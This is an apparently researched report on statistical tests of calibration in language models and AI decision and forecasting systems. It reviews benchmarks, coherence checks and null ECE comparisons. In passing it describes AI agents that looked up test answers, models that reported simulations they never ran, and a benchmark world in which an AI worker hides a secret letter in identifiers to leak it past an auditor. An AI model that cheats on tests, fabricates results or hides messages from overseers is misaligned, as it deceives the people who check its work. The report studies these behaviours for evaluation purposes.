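SBC is a standard check in neural simulation-based inference, where the network returns full distributions and the simulator that generated its training data can supply any number of true values. *Mixed neural posterior estimation for simulators with discrete and continuous parameters* (Boelts, Schröder et al., 2026) applies SBC to the continuous parameters and compares the expected calibration error (ECE) of the discrete ones with a simulated null ECE. Such a network learns to answer one kind of question about one simulator, so its results are weak evidence about the percentages a language model writes in conversation.

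*LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) tested language models' own intervals for numerical estimates and found that their 99% intervals contained the true answer only 65% of the time on average. The questions were fixed and about the real world, with no stated prior or simulator, so the result depends on both the models' knowledge and how well they judge their uncertainty. SBC tests only the reasoning, because it supplies all the relevant knowledge.

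In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) ran the closest experiment to SBC on a language model. They invented worlds with eight classes of protein and six laboratory tests, and gave each model the prior, the exact probabilities governing the tests, and the results so far. The model then stated a probability for each class. Each class was the true one once in each of five worlds, for 40 runs in all.

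Filbry and colleagues measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's distribution and the correct posterior, rather than ranking the true class as SBC does. The divergence is zero only if the two distributions are identical, so this test is stricter than SBC, which a model could pass by repeating the prior. But it requires the correct posterior, which they had to estimate by simulation in their harder worlds because those have no exact formula. SBC would need only the true class, but 40 runs would put about four ranks in each bar of a ten-bar histogram, enough to detect only gross errors.

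Without step-by-step reasoning, all five open models tested were far from the correct posterior, even in the simpler worlds. By the end, they gave the true class at least 30 percentage points less probability, on average, than an ideal Bayesian that chose its own laboratory tests. With reasoning, the three models that supported it came close to the exact answer, and their remaining errors were mostly in arithmetic. Reasoning was not enough in the harder worlds. The models' reasoning identified the need for a simulation, but some models then reported results from simulations they had not run. When Gemini 2.5 Pro could run Python code, it wrote a working simulation and nearly matched the reference.

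Filbry and colleagues also had the models play Twenty Questions about animals. They derived the reference posterior from the model's own probabilities, such as the chance that the answer to "Does it swim?" is yes for a given animal. With reasoning, Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent with its own probabilities for up to ten questions. A model with inaccurate probabilities, such as a high chance that a cat swims, could also do well on this measure if it updated consistently.

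## What can a language model's own samples and answers reveal?

SBC needs a simulator to supply the true values. A language model can act as its own simulator because it can continue a series of coin flips or add examples to a data set. It also assigns a probability to everything it generates. A tester can compare these samples with the model's forecasts or with real data. The tester can also ask the model related questions and check whether the answers are consistent, which doesn't require any outcomes.

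### Forecasts that should not drift

Suppose a forecaster sees 7 heads in 10 flips of a coin and initially considered every possible bias equally likely, which statisticians call a Beta(1, 1) prior. By Bayes' rule, the probability of heads on the next flip is (7 + 1)/(10 + 2) = 8/12, or 66.7%. If that flip is heads, the forecast for the following one rises to 9/13, and if it is tails, the forecast falls to 8/13. The average of the two, weighted by the forecaster's own probabilities, is

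8/12 × 9/13 + 4/12 × 8/13 = 104/156 = 8/12.

The forecast will change, but the forecaster shouldn't expect it to rise or fall on average. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale. Suppose the forecaster invents 100 more flips, drawing each one from the current forecast and updating as if it were real. Over many runs, the average forecast stays at 66.7%, because invented flips contain no information about the coin.

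Individual runs do move, and in a very long run the share of heads settles near a value that varies between runs with a standard deviation of 13 percentage points. This spread equals the forecaster's uncertainty about the coin's bias. A forecaster certain that the bias was 66.7% would give the same forecast for the next flip, but all of their long runs would end near 66.7% heads.

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested language models this way. Several researchers had argued that in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt, approximates Bayesian inference. Falck and colleagues gave each model 20, 50 or 100 random values, told it they were independent draws from the same distribution, and had it continue the series. For coin flips they used 200 continuations per setting. Their first statistic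 subtracted the average of the second half of a continuation from the average of the first half. The second checked whether a value was as strongly related to the next one as to later ones. A model that avoids long runs of heads, as people do when they invent coin flips, could produce the right share of heads and still fail the second check.

To measure how much these statistics vary by chance, they simulated 300 complete sets of continuations from a Bayesian forecaster with a Beta(1, 1) prior and took the middle 95% of the results. For 200 continuations of 100 flips each, with a roughly fair coin, the interval for the first statistic is about ±1.4 percentage points, so the test can detect small drifts.

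The models were Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. After 50 real flips, most of them stayed within the intervals for 25 further flips. GPT-4 was the main exception. Models left the intervals more often over 100 flips. With normally distributed numbers, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed in the main setting. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed when the data were short texts about patients' symptoms and diseases. As the number of real flips grew, the uncertainty of Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 shrank more slowly than a Bayesian's would.

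These models are now of historical interest. Their failures don't show that their forecasts were far from Bayesian ones, since a model with a 1% chance of error at each step will make at least one error in about 63% of its 100-step continuations. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) accepts that such failures rule out exact Bayesian prediction, but argues that a model's forecasts can still be close to Bayesian ones.

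In a later test using ordinary questions, *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B answer the same multiple-choice question many times in a row, with its earlier answers left in the prompt. They calculated the probability of each option directly from the model's output. The average probabilities drifted for about the first five answers and then levelled off. Starting with five independently sampled answers in the prompt removed most of the drift. They note that a stable average is necessary for a martingale but doesn't prove that there is one. The early drift gives testers who estimate confidence by counting answers a reason to collect those answers in separate conversations.

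The same idea applies to beliefs that change during reasoning. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) used a second language model to rate how strongly a model's text supported a claim at the start and end of its reasoning. It then fitted a straight line to predict the change in belief from the starting belief. If beliefs of 20%, 50% and 80% become 10%, 50% and 90%, the slope is 1/3, while a martingale has an expected slope of zero. A positive slope means that the model tends to become more convinced of whatever it believed at the start.

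He et al. found predictable changes of this kind across models such as GPT-4o and Llama 4, on forecasting questions, debates about values and reviews of academic papers. Where the answers were known, larger slopes were associated with worse Brier scores. The slope is zero if every belief rises by 10 points, so it misses that obvious fault. A nonzero slope can also occur without a fault in how the model updates when it takes in outside evidence, because the evidence will usually strengthen first opinions that were too cautious.

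### Does real data look like the model's own?

*Can Generative AI Solve Your In-Context Learning Problem?* (Jesson, Beltran-Velez and Blei, 2024) uses a model's continuations to judge whether the model is suited to a task. The tester has some worked examples, such as film reviews labelled positive or negative, and holds back other real ones. The procedure uses "surprise", the negative log of the probability that the model gave to a piece of text, averaged over its tokens.

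1. Put the n examples in the prompt and have the model add its own, both reviews and labels, until there are N.
2. With all N examples in the prompt, generate n new ones independently of each other.
3. Compute the average surprise of the new examples, and of the real examples held back, given the same prompt.
4. Repeat steps 1 to 3 M times. The "generative predictive p-value" is the share of repetitions in which the generated examples were at least as surprising as the real ones.

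The first step substitutes for drawing one explanation of the data from the language model's posterior, which a tester can't do. In the coin example, adding 1,000 invented flips to the 10 real ones narrows the possible biases almost to a single value, and across runs each value comes up in proportion to its posterior probability. Jesson and colleagues prove that, with infinitely many added examples, the result equals the p-value from a standard Bayesian check. The proof assumes the model behaves like a Bayesian, but Falck and colleagues' results cast doubt on this for long continuations. Jesson and colleagues added only 10 examples in their language experiments.

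They tried the method with Llama 2 7B on four tasks. The model did well on two (judging the sentiment of film reviews and sorting news by topic) and barely beat guessing on the other two (deciding whether two medical questions mean the same, and whether one sentence implies another). They predicted failure when the p-value fell below a threshold. With 4 to 64 examples in the prompt, these predictions were right more than half the time at every threshold from 1% to 50%. A version without step 1 took less computation and raised fewer false alarms, but it missed more of the tasks the model couldn't do. The method also beat guessing on numerical data and small images, with models trained from scratch for the purpose.

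This evidence is modest because the main language results cover four tasks and one model from 2023. There were also only 20 repetitions, so the 1% and 5% thresholds both reject only when no generated set was as surprising as the real one.

A low p-value means that the real data are unusual under the model, but the cause may be the wording of the questions rather than the probabilities of the answers. Testing only the labels might not detect wrong probabilities either. If a model gives 50% to each of two labels, the real labels are exactly as probable under the model as the labels it generates, just as a constant report of 50% always gets the Brier score it implies.

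The test is also one-sided, so if the model's own examples are more surprising than the real ones, the p-value is high and the model passes. This is common with long texts.

### Surprise in human text and in generated text

A model's entropy is its average surprise at text it generates, and its log loss is its average surprise at human text. If the two are equal, the model has calibrated entropy. Comparing them is like comparing expected and actual Brier scores. For a report of 90%, the expected surprise is −0.9 ln 0.9 − 0.1 ln 0.1 = 0.33. The model that got 14 of 20 such answers right had an average surprise of 0.76, which is higher than it would be if its 90% reports were accurate.

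Language models that generate long texts show the opposite pattern, predicting their own text less well than human text. *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (Braverman, Chen and colleagues, 2019) measured this with perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next words that would be as hard to predict. GPT-2's perplexity was 23.7 on human text and 61.2 on its own long texts. The three other models also had higher perplexity on their own text, and the smallest increase was from 28.1 to 34.7.

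GPT-2 therefore looks underconfident, as if its probabilities were too spread out. But the gap is small at the start of a text and grows with length, which suggests that errors build up. During training, the model predicts each next word from human text. When it generates, it continues from its own words, and any odd ones make further odd words more likely. If each token had a 1 in 1,000 chance of derailing the text, 64% of texts would be derailed after 1,024 tokens. Braverman and colleagues proved that errors can build up even when each single prediction is accurate. In the worst case, a model with an average error of ε per word can have an entropy that is wrong by an amount proportional to √(εT) over T words.

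The problem persists in larger models. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) tested base models, which are trained to predict text but not to follow instructions. The models came from four families and had between 0.4 and 72 billion parameters. Each continued 5,000 Wikipedia passages, stories and computer programs, up to 1,024 tokens. In the newer families, a tenfold increase in size reduced the gap by about 26% for both kinds of prose and 55% for code. In the older families, size made almost no difference for prose.

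Cao and colleagues suggest that rare words explain the difference between prose and code. If the frequency of the i-th most common token is proportional to 1/i^α, then a model trained on m tokens generates a token that appeared only once in that data with probability proportional to m^(1/α − 1). In prose α is close to 1, so the exponent is close to zero and more data barely reduces this probability. In code α is about 1.5, and ten times as much data cuts the probability by about half. The measured exponents were fairly close to these predictions, but three data sets can't establish the relationship.

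Chatbots write long, coherent texts partly because developers change these probabilities. Cao and colleagues found that instruction training reduced entropy but also lowered the probability that models gave to human text. Sampling at a lower "temperature", which favours likely tokens, had the same two effects. After instruction training, the largest models had too little entropy, so by this measure they went from underconfident to overconfident.

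All of this is weak evidence about whether a model's stated confidence in a fact is right. The probability of a text depends on its wording as well as its content, so a model can spread probability over many ways of continuing a sentence even when nearly all of them give the same answer.

### Answers that contradict each other

If a model gives 60% to an event and 60% to its opposite, at least one report is wrong, whatever the outcome. At those probabilities, a bettor could sell two tickets for 60 cents each, one paying $1 if the event happens and the other paying $1 if it doesn't. The bettor would collect $1.20 and pay out exactly $1. Such a guaranteed profit is called a Dutch book. Reports are coherent if a single probability distribution could produce them all, and the mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that a Dutch book exists exactly when they are not coherent.

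Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, measured the size of such contradictions in two ways. The first is the profit a bettor could guarantee by trading with an automated market that starts from the model's reports. For reports of p for an event and q for its opposite, the profit is

−2 log[√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)],

which is zero when p + q = 1. Reports of 50% and 60% give a profit of 0.010. Reports of 89% and 1% also miss 100% by 10 points, but give 0.057, because the same gap is more serious near 0% and 100%.

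The second measure uses a null model, a hypothetical forecaster who simulates the world n times for each question and reports how often the event happened. Sampling noise would keep these reports from adding up perfectly. With 100 simulations per question, the sum of two reports near 50% has a standard deviation of about 7 points, so a sum of 110% would be 1.4 standard deviations too high. Paleka and colleagues rescale the number of standard deviations so that it doesn't depend on n.

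One study applied ten consistency checks to models from 2024, asking each question separately. One of these is another form of the martingale property. It requires the probability of A to equal the average of its probabilities given B and given not-B, weighted by the probabilities of B and not-B. OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, failed this check in 47% of cases based on questions from forecasting sites. A case counted as a failure if a bettor could profit from the contradiction at least as much as from probabilities of 50% for an event and 60% for its opposite. The model failed 58% of the checks on opposites and 56% of those that only reworded a question.

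More consistent models also tended to be more accurate. Among forecasters that beat a constant 50%, the correlation between overall inconsistency (by the second measure) and the Brier score was 0.85 on questions from forecasting sites and 0.66 on questions based on news articles. But this doesn't show that consistency produces accuracy. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to remove one kind of contradiction, neither its accuracy nor its performance on other checks reliably improved. A forecaster who always answers 50% also passes seven of the ten checks, including those on opposites and rewordings.

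Checking selected pairs and triples can miss contradictions that involve many reports at once. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) instead used linear programming, a standard optimization method, to search for the best set of bets on all the reports together. They divided a stock's next-day return into four ranges and asked for the probability of each range and of every combination, 14 events in all. In one example, a model gave 40.00% and 38.33% to two neighbouring ranges but 81.67% to the two combined. A bettor who spreads a total stake of $1 equally over these three events can guarantee a profit of 1.1 cents. This profit equals the smallest error that could explain the contradiction, since at least one of the three reports must be wrong by at least 1.1 percentage points.

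They tested 15 models, including several from 2026, on 100 combinations of stock and date. The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.2 cents per dollar for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. Brier scores varied much less, from 0.197 to 0.216, but the models' rankings on the two measures were very similar (a rank correlation of 0.91).

Andrews and Sarkar ran their further experiments on GPT-OSS-120B. 95% of its answers were identical in all five repetitions, so random variation wasn't the main cause of its contradictions. The prompt mattered more. Irrelevant remarks from the user could raise the profit tenfold, and one of the worst was that the user had a gut feeling the probability was around 70%. Asking about all 14 events at once almost eliminated the contradictions. This suggests that the model can make its probabilities consistent when it sees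 them together, so a tester should ask related questions in separate conversations.

How the tester reads the probabilities also matters. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) studied 160 items that each had exactly one of three labels. For each label, they asked separately whether it applied and whether it did not, which gave 480 pairs of opposite questions. They tested Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text, and Qwen3.8-27B, an open language model whose probabilities they read in two ways.

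| Source of the probabilities | Average distance of the sum from 100% | Above 50% for both | Below 50% for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 6.4 points | 31 pairs | 1 pair |
| Qwen, first token of the answer | 29.3 points | 4 pairs | 196 pairs |
| Qwen, written probability | 12.2 points | 47 pairs | 10 pairs |

The two readings of Qwen's probabilities erred in opposite directions, so part of the incoherence comes from how the probabilities are reported. Jev's errors were about five times as large as the variation in its answers to identical requests could explain.

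Coherence tests can sometimes prove miscalibration without any outcomes. Since exactly one of the three labels applies to each item, one third of the statements that a label applies must be true. Jev gave these statements an average probability of 38%, so its reports were too high by almost 5 percentage points on average, whichever labels were correct.

### Coherence and honesty

Contradictions between a language model's probability reports in different conversations are weak evidence that it misreported anything, because its probabilities may change between conversations. At least one report would have to be wrong if the model had one fixed set of probabilities. Andrews and Sarkar found that GPT-OSS-120B's forecasts became less coherent when a user mentioned having had coffee, but each forecast may still have matched the model's internal state in that conversation.

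Coherent reports can be false or insincere. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%, against whom no Dutch book (a set of bets that guarantees a loss) is possible. Nor is one possible against a system that assigns 70% to rain but reports 90% for rain and 10% for no rain.

Some distortions do make a system's reports inconsistent with each other. Suppose a system assigns 50%, 25% and 25% to three options but doubles the log odds of each probability before reporting it. It then reports 50%, 10% and 10%, which add up to only 70%. The reports for any one option and its opposite still add up to 100%, because their log odds remain equal in size and opposite in sign after doubling. An honest system that was overconfident in the same way would give the same inconsistent reports. A dishonest system could also avoid the inconsistency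 by first choosing a false distribution over the three options and then answering every question from it.

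## What have such tests found in AI systems?

Researchers often publish an AI system's expected calibration error (ECE) without the null ECE that chance alone would produce. Two studies from autumn 2026 simulate the null ECE for decision models. These models read a text and a question with fixed options and return a probability for each option, without writing an answer. Software can act on the probabilities, for example by passing uncertain cases to a person.

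### Decision models compared with chance

Sharma, Duncan and colleagues (2026) tested six decision models in *Typedbench*. One was Jev, the commercial model from the coherence tests. Two were versions of Laya, an open model with 421 million parameters, and three were different sizes of Kev, which is built on open Qwen language models. For comparison, they also tested two ordinary language models, which had to choose an option by its letter. They read these two models' probabilities from the first token.

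A program generated the test items, such as support tickets and emails, and stated rules determine the correct answers. For example, a ticket's priority is 0 to 2 points for the urgency of the problem, plus one point if the customer is angry and another if they have a premium account.

For each question, Sharma and colleagues kept the model's confidences fixed, used them as probabilities to simulate 200 sets of right and wrong answers, and divided the real expected calibration error (ECE) by the average simulated one. A perfectly calibrated model gets a ratio of 1 on average, but chance can raise it to about 1.5. The table gives the ratios for four questions with 500 items each.

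| Model | Ticket priority | Email urgency | Phishing or not | Type of attack | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.13.0 | 2.2 | 1.9 | 4.3 | 1.8 | underconfident |
| Laya, English | 3.3 | 4.3 | 2.7 | 5.4 | mostly overconfident |
| Laya, typed decisions | 1.3 | 4.0 | 7.0 | 10.2 | mixed |
| Kev 0.8B | 2.7 | 8.3 | 4.1 | 4.6 | underconfident |
| Kev 4B | 2.8 | 4.6 | 4.6 | 3.9 | underconfident |
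| Kev 9B | 2.8 | 4.6 | 3.4 | 2.3 | underconfident |
| Gemma 4 31B | 25.4 | 1.0 | 8.0 | 6.5 | mostly overconfident |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1.9 | 3.3 | 4.9 | 3.1 | mixed |

All but two of the 32 ratios are above 1.5, but even a small error can produce a high ratio. The null ECE ranged from 0.002, for nearly certain answers, to 0.049, so a ratio of 4 can mean an ECE of less than one percentage point or of almost 20. For the same real error, the ratio also rises with the number of items. Four times as many items would halve the null ECE and roughly double the ratio.

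The ratios for ticket priority are probably too high, because the simulation assumes that answers are independent. All 500 tickets come from only 15 templates, so a model that misreads one template will tend to get many of that template's tickets wrong.

Jev's underconfidence can lead to bad decisions even though its answers are good. Suppose that missing a phishing email does 20 times as much harm as a false alarm. Software should then flag any email with more than a 1 in 21 chance (4.8%) of being an attack. Jev classified about 98% of the emails correctly, but it gave nearly all the legitimate ones more than a 4.8% chance of being attacks, so this rule flagged 498 of the 500 emails.

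Jev could also be overconfident. Sharma and colleagues deleted the account type from the tickets, which left two priority levels equally plausible. Jev gave its preferred level a probability of 89% on average, although neither should have received more than about 50%. The Kev models gave their preferred levels between 28% and 51%.

### Opposite errors in one model

In the other study, *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon*, Khan and Misri (2026) tested only Laya. They sorted 1,065 questions into four groups by type and number of options. For each group, they simulated 300 sets of right and wrong answers from Laya's confidences. The last column of the table gives the ECE that only 5% of the simulations exceeded.

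| Questions | Number | Average confidence | Right | ECE | Exceeded by chance 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3–5 options | 681 | 63% | 69% | 0.054 | 0.052 |
| 12 options | 270 | 95% | 72% | 0.225 | 0.036 |
| Ratings on a scale | 89 | 67% | 58% | 0.137 | 0.138 |
| Yes or no | 25 | 84% | 96% | 0.154 | 0.195 |

The ECE of 0.154 in the yes-or-no group is within the range of chance because the group is so small. The overconfidence on questions with 12 options is far outside that range. The result for 3–5 options is only just outside it, but the evidence of underconfidence there is stronger than this suggests. Laya's accuracy was 5.4 percentage points higher than its average confidence, a gap of about three standard deviations for 681 questions.

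Across all the questions, the ECE was only 0.073, because Laya's overconfidence in one large group partly cancelled its underconfidence in another. Khan and Misri contrast this with the average over the four groups, 0.143. That average somewhat overstates the hidden error, since it gives the 25 yes-or-no questions as much weight as the 681 with 3–5 options. Weighting the groups by size gives 0.107.

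Much of the overconfidence comes from a stored setting called the temperature. Before reporting probabilities, Laya divides the scores behind them by this number. A temperature below 1 makes the probabilities more extreme, and one above 1 makes them less extreme. The software used 0.5 for questions with 11 or more options, but Khan and Misri's estimates of the best value range from about 1.1 to 2.1, depending on how they treated probabilities rounded to zero in the log.

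A single correction for all questions worsened the overall ECE from 0.073 to 0.173. Separate corrections for the four groups halved the average group ECE to 0.073 on questions not used for fitting. When those questions also came from a different set, the average was 0.099.

Khan and Misri suspect that the errors also vary within the groups. Among questions with 3–5 options, Laya was underconfident by 22 points in Japanese and overconfident by 15 in Arabic. However, the 322 multilingual questions cover 12 languages, or about 27 questions each. With samples that small, chance alone gives each gap a standard deviation of about 9 points, so extremes like these are not very surprising among 12 languages.

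All the questions and labels are synthetic. A language model wrote each question to fit a chosen answer, and Khan and Misri kept the question only if the same model chose that answer without seeing the label. A second language model agreed with 94% to 99% of the labels in each set. An answer therefore counts as right when it agrees with a language model, and the results may not carry over to real support tickets.

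### Tests with known probabilities

A tester who knows the true probability of each event can compare the reports with those probabilities directly, so chance in the outcomes no longer matters. *ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses three simulated worlds built for this purpose, in which models predict whether a journal accepts a paper, whether an AI worker is leaking a secret, and whether a company defaults on its debt.

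In the second world, a worker files reports under 16-letter identifiers that it generates itself. Half the time, it hides a secret letter at a fixed position in the identifier. Otherwise all the letters are random. Suppose an auditor knows that the secret is one of eight letters. If the letter at that position is one of the eight, the probability that the worker hid the secret there is

½ / (½ + ½ × 8/26) = 76%.

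If it isn't one of the eight, the probability is zero. Dai and colleagues left the models to work out which position mattered from examples of other reports with known outcomes.

Dai and colleagues compared eight decision models with eight ordinary language models, giving each 25 examples. They measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true and reported probabilities. GPT-5.6 Terra's reports were closest to the true probabilities on journal decisions, and Claude Sonnet 5.5's were closest in the other two worlds.

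More examples didn't always help. On journal decisions, 50 examples reduced Jev's divergence from 0.248 to 0.203 but raised GPT-5.6 Luna's from 0.199 to 0.411. For scale, if an event has a 50% chance, a report of 79% has a divergence of 0.2 and a report of 87% has a divergence of about 0.4. Luna's results varied considerably between repetitions, so it is uncertain how much the examples worsened its reports.

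These worlds can also test methods for measuring calibration. Dai and colleagues calculated the multicalibration error of a perfect predictor, which reported the true probabilities. This error is the largest gap between reports and outcomes in any of about 50 overlapping groups of cases, with the reports sorted into bins and each gap weighted by the number of cases. The predictor's true error is zero, but chance inflated the estimate above zero at every sample size, just as it inflates the ECE. The estimate shrank as the sample grew.

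Known probabilities can also reveal cheating. Some AI agents that had access to the test answers got every case right, which is more than the visible information allows. Their programs often looked up the answers.

In the LifeEval test from *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) told a model a person's sex and current age. The model guessed the person's age at death and gave the probability that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables show how likely each guess is to be that close.

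The 11 models, released in 2024 and 2025, did not adjust their confidence enough to the difficulty of the question. They were overconfident for guesses within one year, where their average confidence was 34.2% and the true probability was 9.6%. They were underconfident for guesses within 20 years, where their average confidence was 80.5% and the true probability was 92.0%. Psychologists have long observed the same "hard–easy effect" in people.

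This effect can be an artefact when researchers classify questions as hard because many answers turned out wrong. Someone who correctly reports 50% for every question in a mixed set will look overconfident on the ones that proved hard and underconfident on the ones that proved easy. LifeEval avoids this problem because each question states its margin of error, which gives the model the information it needs to report a lower probability for a one-year margin than for a 20-year margin.

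The five reasoning models did much better than the six chat models. Their average ECE was 0.037, against 0.150 for the chat models, and their confidence had a correlation of 0.94 with the true probabilities, against 0.48. Claude Haiku 3, an older small model, did worst. Its average confidence was 80%, but its guesses had a 53% chance of being close enough. Of the chat models' reports, 91% were multiples of 5%.

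Michael and colleagues tested the same models on five sets of ordinary questions, where chance does affect the results. Across all six sets, the models' average confidence was 88% and their average accuracy was 79%. They were overconfident on logic puzzles from law school admission tests and mostly underconfident on science trivia and reading comprehension. Only 86 logic puzzles remained after data cleaning, so a single model's accuracy on them has a standard error of about 5 percentage points.

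### Forecasts of real events

Questions about future events are useful because a model can't have memorized the answers. But the four forecasting studies below do not compare their results with simulated outcomes. Where they publish enough detail, this report adds its own estimates of chance variation, calculated from their figures.

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nel (2025) used a benchmark called KalshiBench to test five models from 2025 on 300 questions from Kalshi, a US prediction market. The questions were settled in October and November of that year. Each model gave a yes-or-no answer and the probability that the correct answer was "yes". Nel reported an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.120 for Claude Opus 4.5 and much higher values for the others, and concluded that all five were overconfident.

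The ECEs of the other four models are misleading because these models often seem to have reported confidence in their own answer instead of the probability of "yes". The number of "no" answers in the table is approximate and derived from Nel's other published scores.

| Model | Reported ECE | "No" answers | Reports below 50% | Average confidence in answer | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.120 | about 190 | 177 | 74% | 69% |
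| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.284 | about 200 | 42 | 74% | 64% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.297 | about 225 | 117 | 82% | 66% |
| Kimi-K2 | 0.298 | about 210 | 70 | 79% | 67% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.395 | about 230 | 1 | 80% | 65% |

GPT-5.2 answered "no" about 230 times but gave only one probability below 50%. If it was 95% sure of a "no", it apparently reported 95%, and Nel counted this as a 95% forecast of "yes". Nel's table of results by confidence level supports this reading. The accuracies listed for GPT-5.2 add up to 121 correct answers, about the number of questions settled as "yes", but the model answered 196 questions correctly.

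Even so, these four models were overconfident. The last two columns don't depend on which of the two probabilities a model reported, and they differ by 9 to 16 percentage points. With about 300 questions, the standard deviation of this difference due to chance alone is at most 2.6 points. Nel also concludes that extended reasoning makes calibration worse, but the evidence for this is much weaker because it comes largely from GPT-5.2's ECE.

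Claude Opus 4.5 mostly reported the probability of "yes", so its ECE is meaningful. Its observed ECE was 0.120. If its reports were calibrated, chance alone would produce an average ECE of about 0.058, with a standard deviation of 0.015. The observed ECE is about four standard deviations above that average, too far for chance to explain.

Claude's errors were clearest at the extremes. It gave 36 events a probability below 10%, with an average of 5.4%. Its reports implied that about two of them would happen, but seven did. If the reports were accurate, the probability of seven or more would be 0.003. It gave 20 events a probability above 90%, which implied that about one would not happen, but six did not. One or two of these cases may involve the same mix-up over "no" answers. Judged by the answers themselves, though, Claude was still wrong 21% of the time when it was more than 90% confident.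 The other four models were wrong between 15% and 32% of the time at that level of confidence.

In *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025) reached a more favourable conclusion using a larger set of questions from the same market. Their Prophet Arena benchmark contains 72,136 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a particular team will win the championship, about 1,367 events settled before 11 October 2025. Three quarters of the events were in sports. The models saw recent news and the current market prices. GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 had ECEs of 0.041 to 0.043, compared with 0.069 for the market prices.

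If all 72,136 outcomes were independent and the reports were spread evenly over ten bins, the null ECE would be about 0.004. But questions about the same event are linked. For example, only one team can win the championship. If each event counted as one observation, the null ECE would be about 0.027. The errors of these three models were therefore probably real, but quite small. The models knew the market prices, so the result doesn't show how well calibrated they would be without that information.

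Yang and colleagues also found that the models were more cautious than the market, but they showed this only for questions that resolved "yes". Lower probabilities on those questions are not evidence of underconfidence, because a forecaster with less information will usually give them even if it is perfectly calibrated. Suppose a market correctly gives 90% to half of all events and 10% to the rest, while another forecaster gives 50% to everything. Both are calibrated, but on the events that happen, the market's average probability is 82% and the other forecaster's is 50%.

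*Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) tested four Claude models from 2025 and two older Qwen models on questions from Polymarket, another prediction market, giving them only the text of each question. It mainly compares Brier scores, so it provides little evidence about calibration. On about 1,500 questions settled from the end of June 2025 onward, the Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192. Always reporting the overall share of "yes" outcomes would have scored 0.216. Since that constant forecast is perfectly calibrated, the Claude models must have gained more by separating likely from unlikely events than they lost through miscalibration. But the training data for three of the four extended beyond June 2025, so it may have included some of the answers.

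Ding, Guo and Xu (2026) tested more recent models in *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*. They had four AI systems with web search forecast all 104 matches of the football tournament, about 24 hours before each match. The results each system rated most likely happened more often than its stated probabilities implied, so all four looked underconfident.

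| System | Most likely result was right | Implied average confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 66% | 55% | 0.116 |
| GPT-5.5 | 68% | 57% | 0.111 |
| Grok (Expert Mode) | 68% | 59% | 0.097 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65% | 59% | 0.068 |

Ding and colleagues don't give the average confidence, but all four reliability curves were above the diagonal. If that holds in every bin, the average confidence is the accuracy minus the ECE. With 104 matches, the share of correct forecasts has a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points, so the systems were underconfident by 1.4 to 2.4 standard deviations. If the reports were spread evenly over five bins, the null ECE would be about 0.08, which is higher than Gemini's ECE.

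The agreement between the four systems adds little to the evidence. They chose the same result in 92% of matches, so a tournament with few upsets would make all of them look underconfident. This seems to be what happened, because the betting odds also gave the favourites too low a chance. The study is therefore only weak evidence that these systems are generally underconfident.

### Differences between models

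Many of these papers rank models by ECE, but a difference between two ECEs can be due to chance. Among five representative models, Yang and colleagues rank Claude Sonnet 4 first, GPT-5 second and Grok 4 third, but their ECEs of 0.041, 0.042 and 0.043 are far too close to separate them. In the World Cup study, Ding and colleagues conclude that calibration distinguishes the systems where accuracy doesn't, and call Gemini the best calibrated. But Gemini had the smallest gap between confidence and accuracy mainly because it was among the most confident systems in a tournament where the favourites did well. If only 57 of the favoured results had happened, instead of about 70, Claude's average confidence would have matched its accuracy almost exactly, while Gemini would have been overconfident by about 4 points.

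Six of the studies described here report an ECE, but only the two on decision models compare it with simulated outcomes. Sharma and colleagues note that *KalshiBench* and two other studies, one covering 80 models, omit this comparison. These papers are not a representative sample, but they suggest that the comparison is still uncommon.

The errors that clearly exceed chance include both overconfidence and underconfidence. The 2025 models in *KalshiBench* were overconfident about future events, and so was Laya on questions with 12 options. Jev and Kev were usually underconfident. The hard–easy effect explains only part of this, because Kev was underconfident even about ticket priority, where its largest version was right 57% of the time.

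## When does an honest forecaster fail the test?

An honest forecaster can fail the test by being wrong. A forecaster can also fail when every stated probability is correct, because the null model also assumes that the outcomes are independent, that the recorded answers are right, and that the choice of questions is unrelated to how they turned out. A small p-value is evidence against the combination of all these assumptions, including the assumption that the probabilities are correct, and the tester has to work out which one is false.

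### Outcomes that move together

Suppose a forecaster gives 80% to each of 100 events, and 70 of them happen. If the events are independent, the number that happen has a standard deviation of 4, and the probability of 70 or fewer is about 0.01. Now suppose the events form ten independent blocks of ten, and either all the events in a block happen or none do. Each event still has an 80% chance, so every report is still correct. But the total is now 70 or fewer whenever no events happen in at least three of the blocks, which has a probability of 0.32. A one-sided test at the 5% level that assumes all 100 events are independent would reject this forecaster about one time in three.

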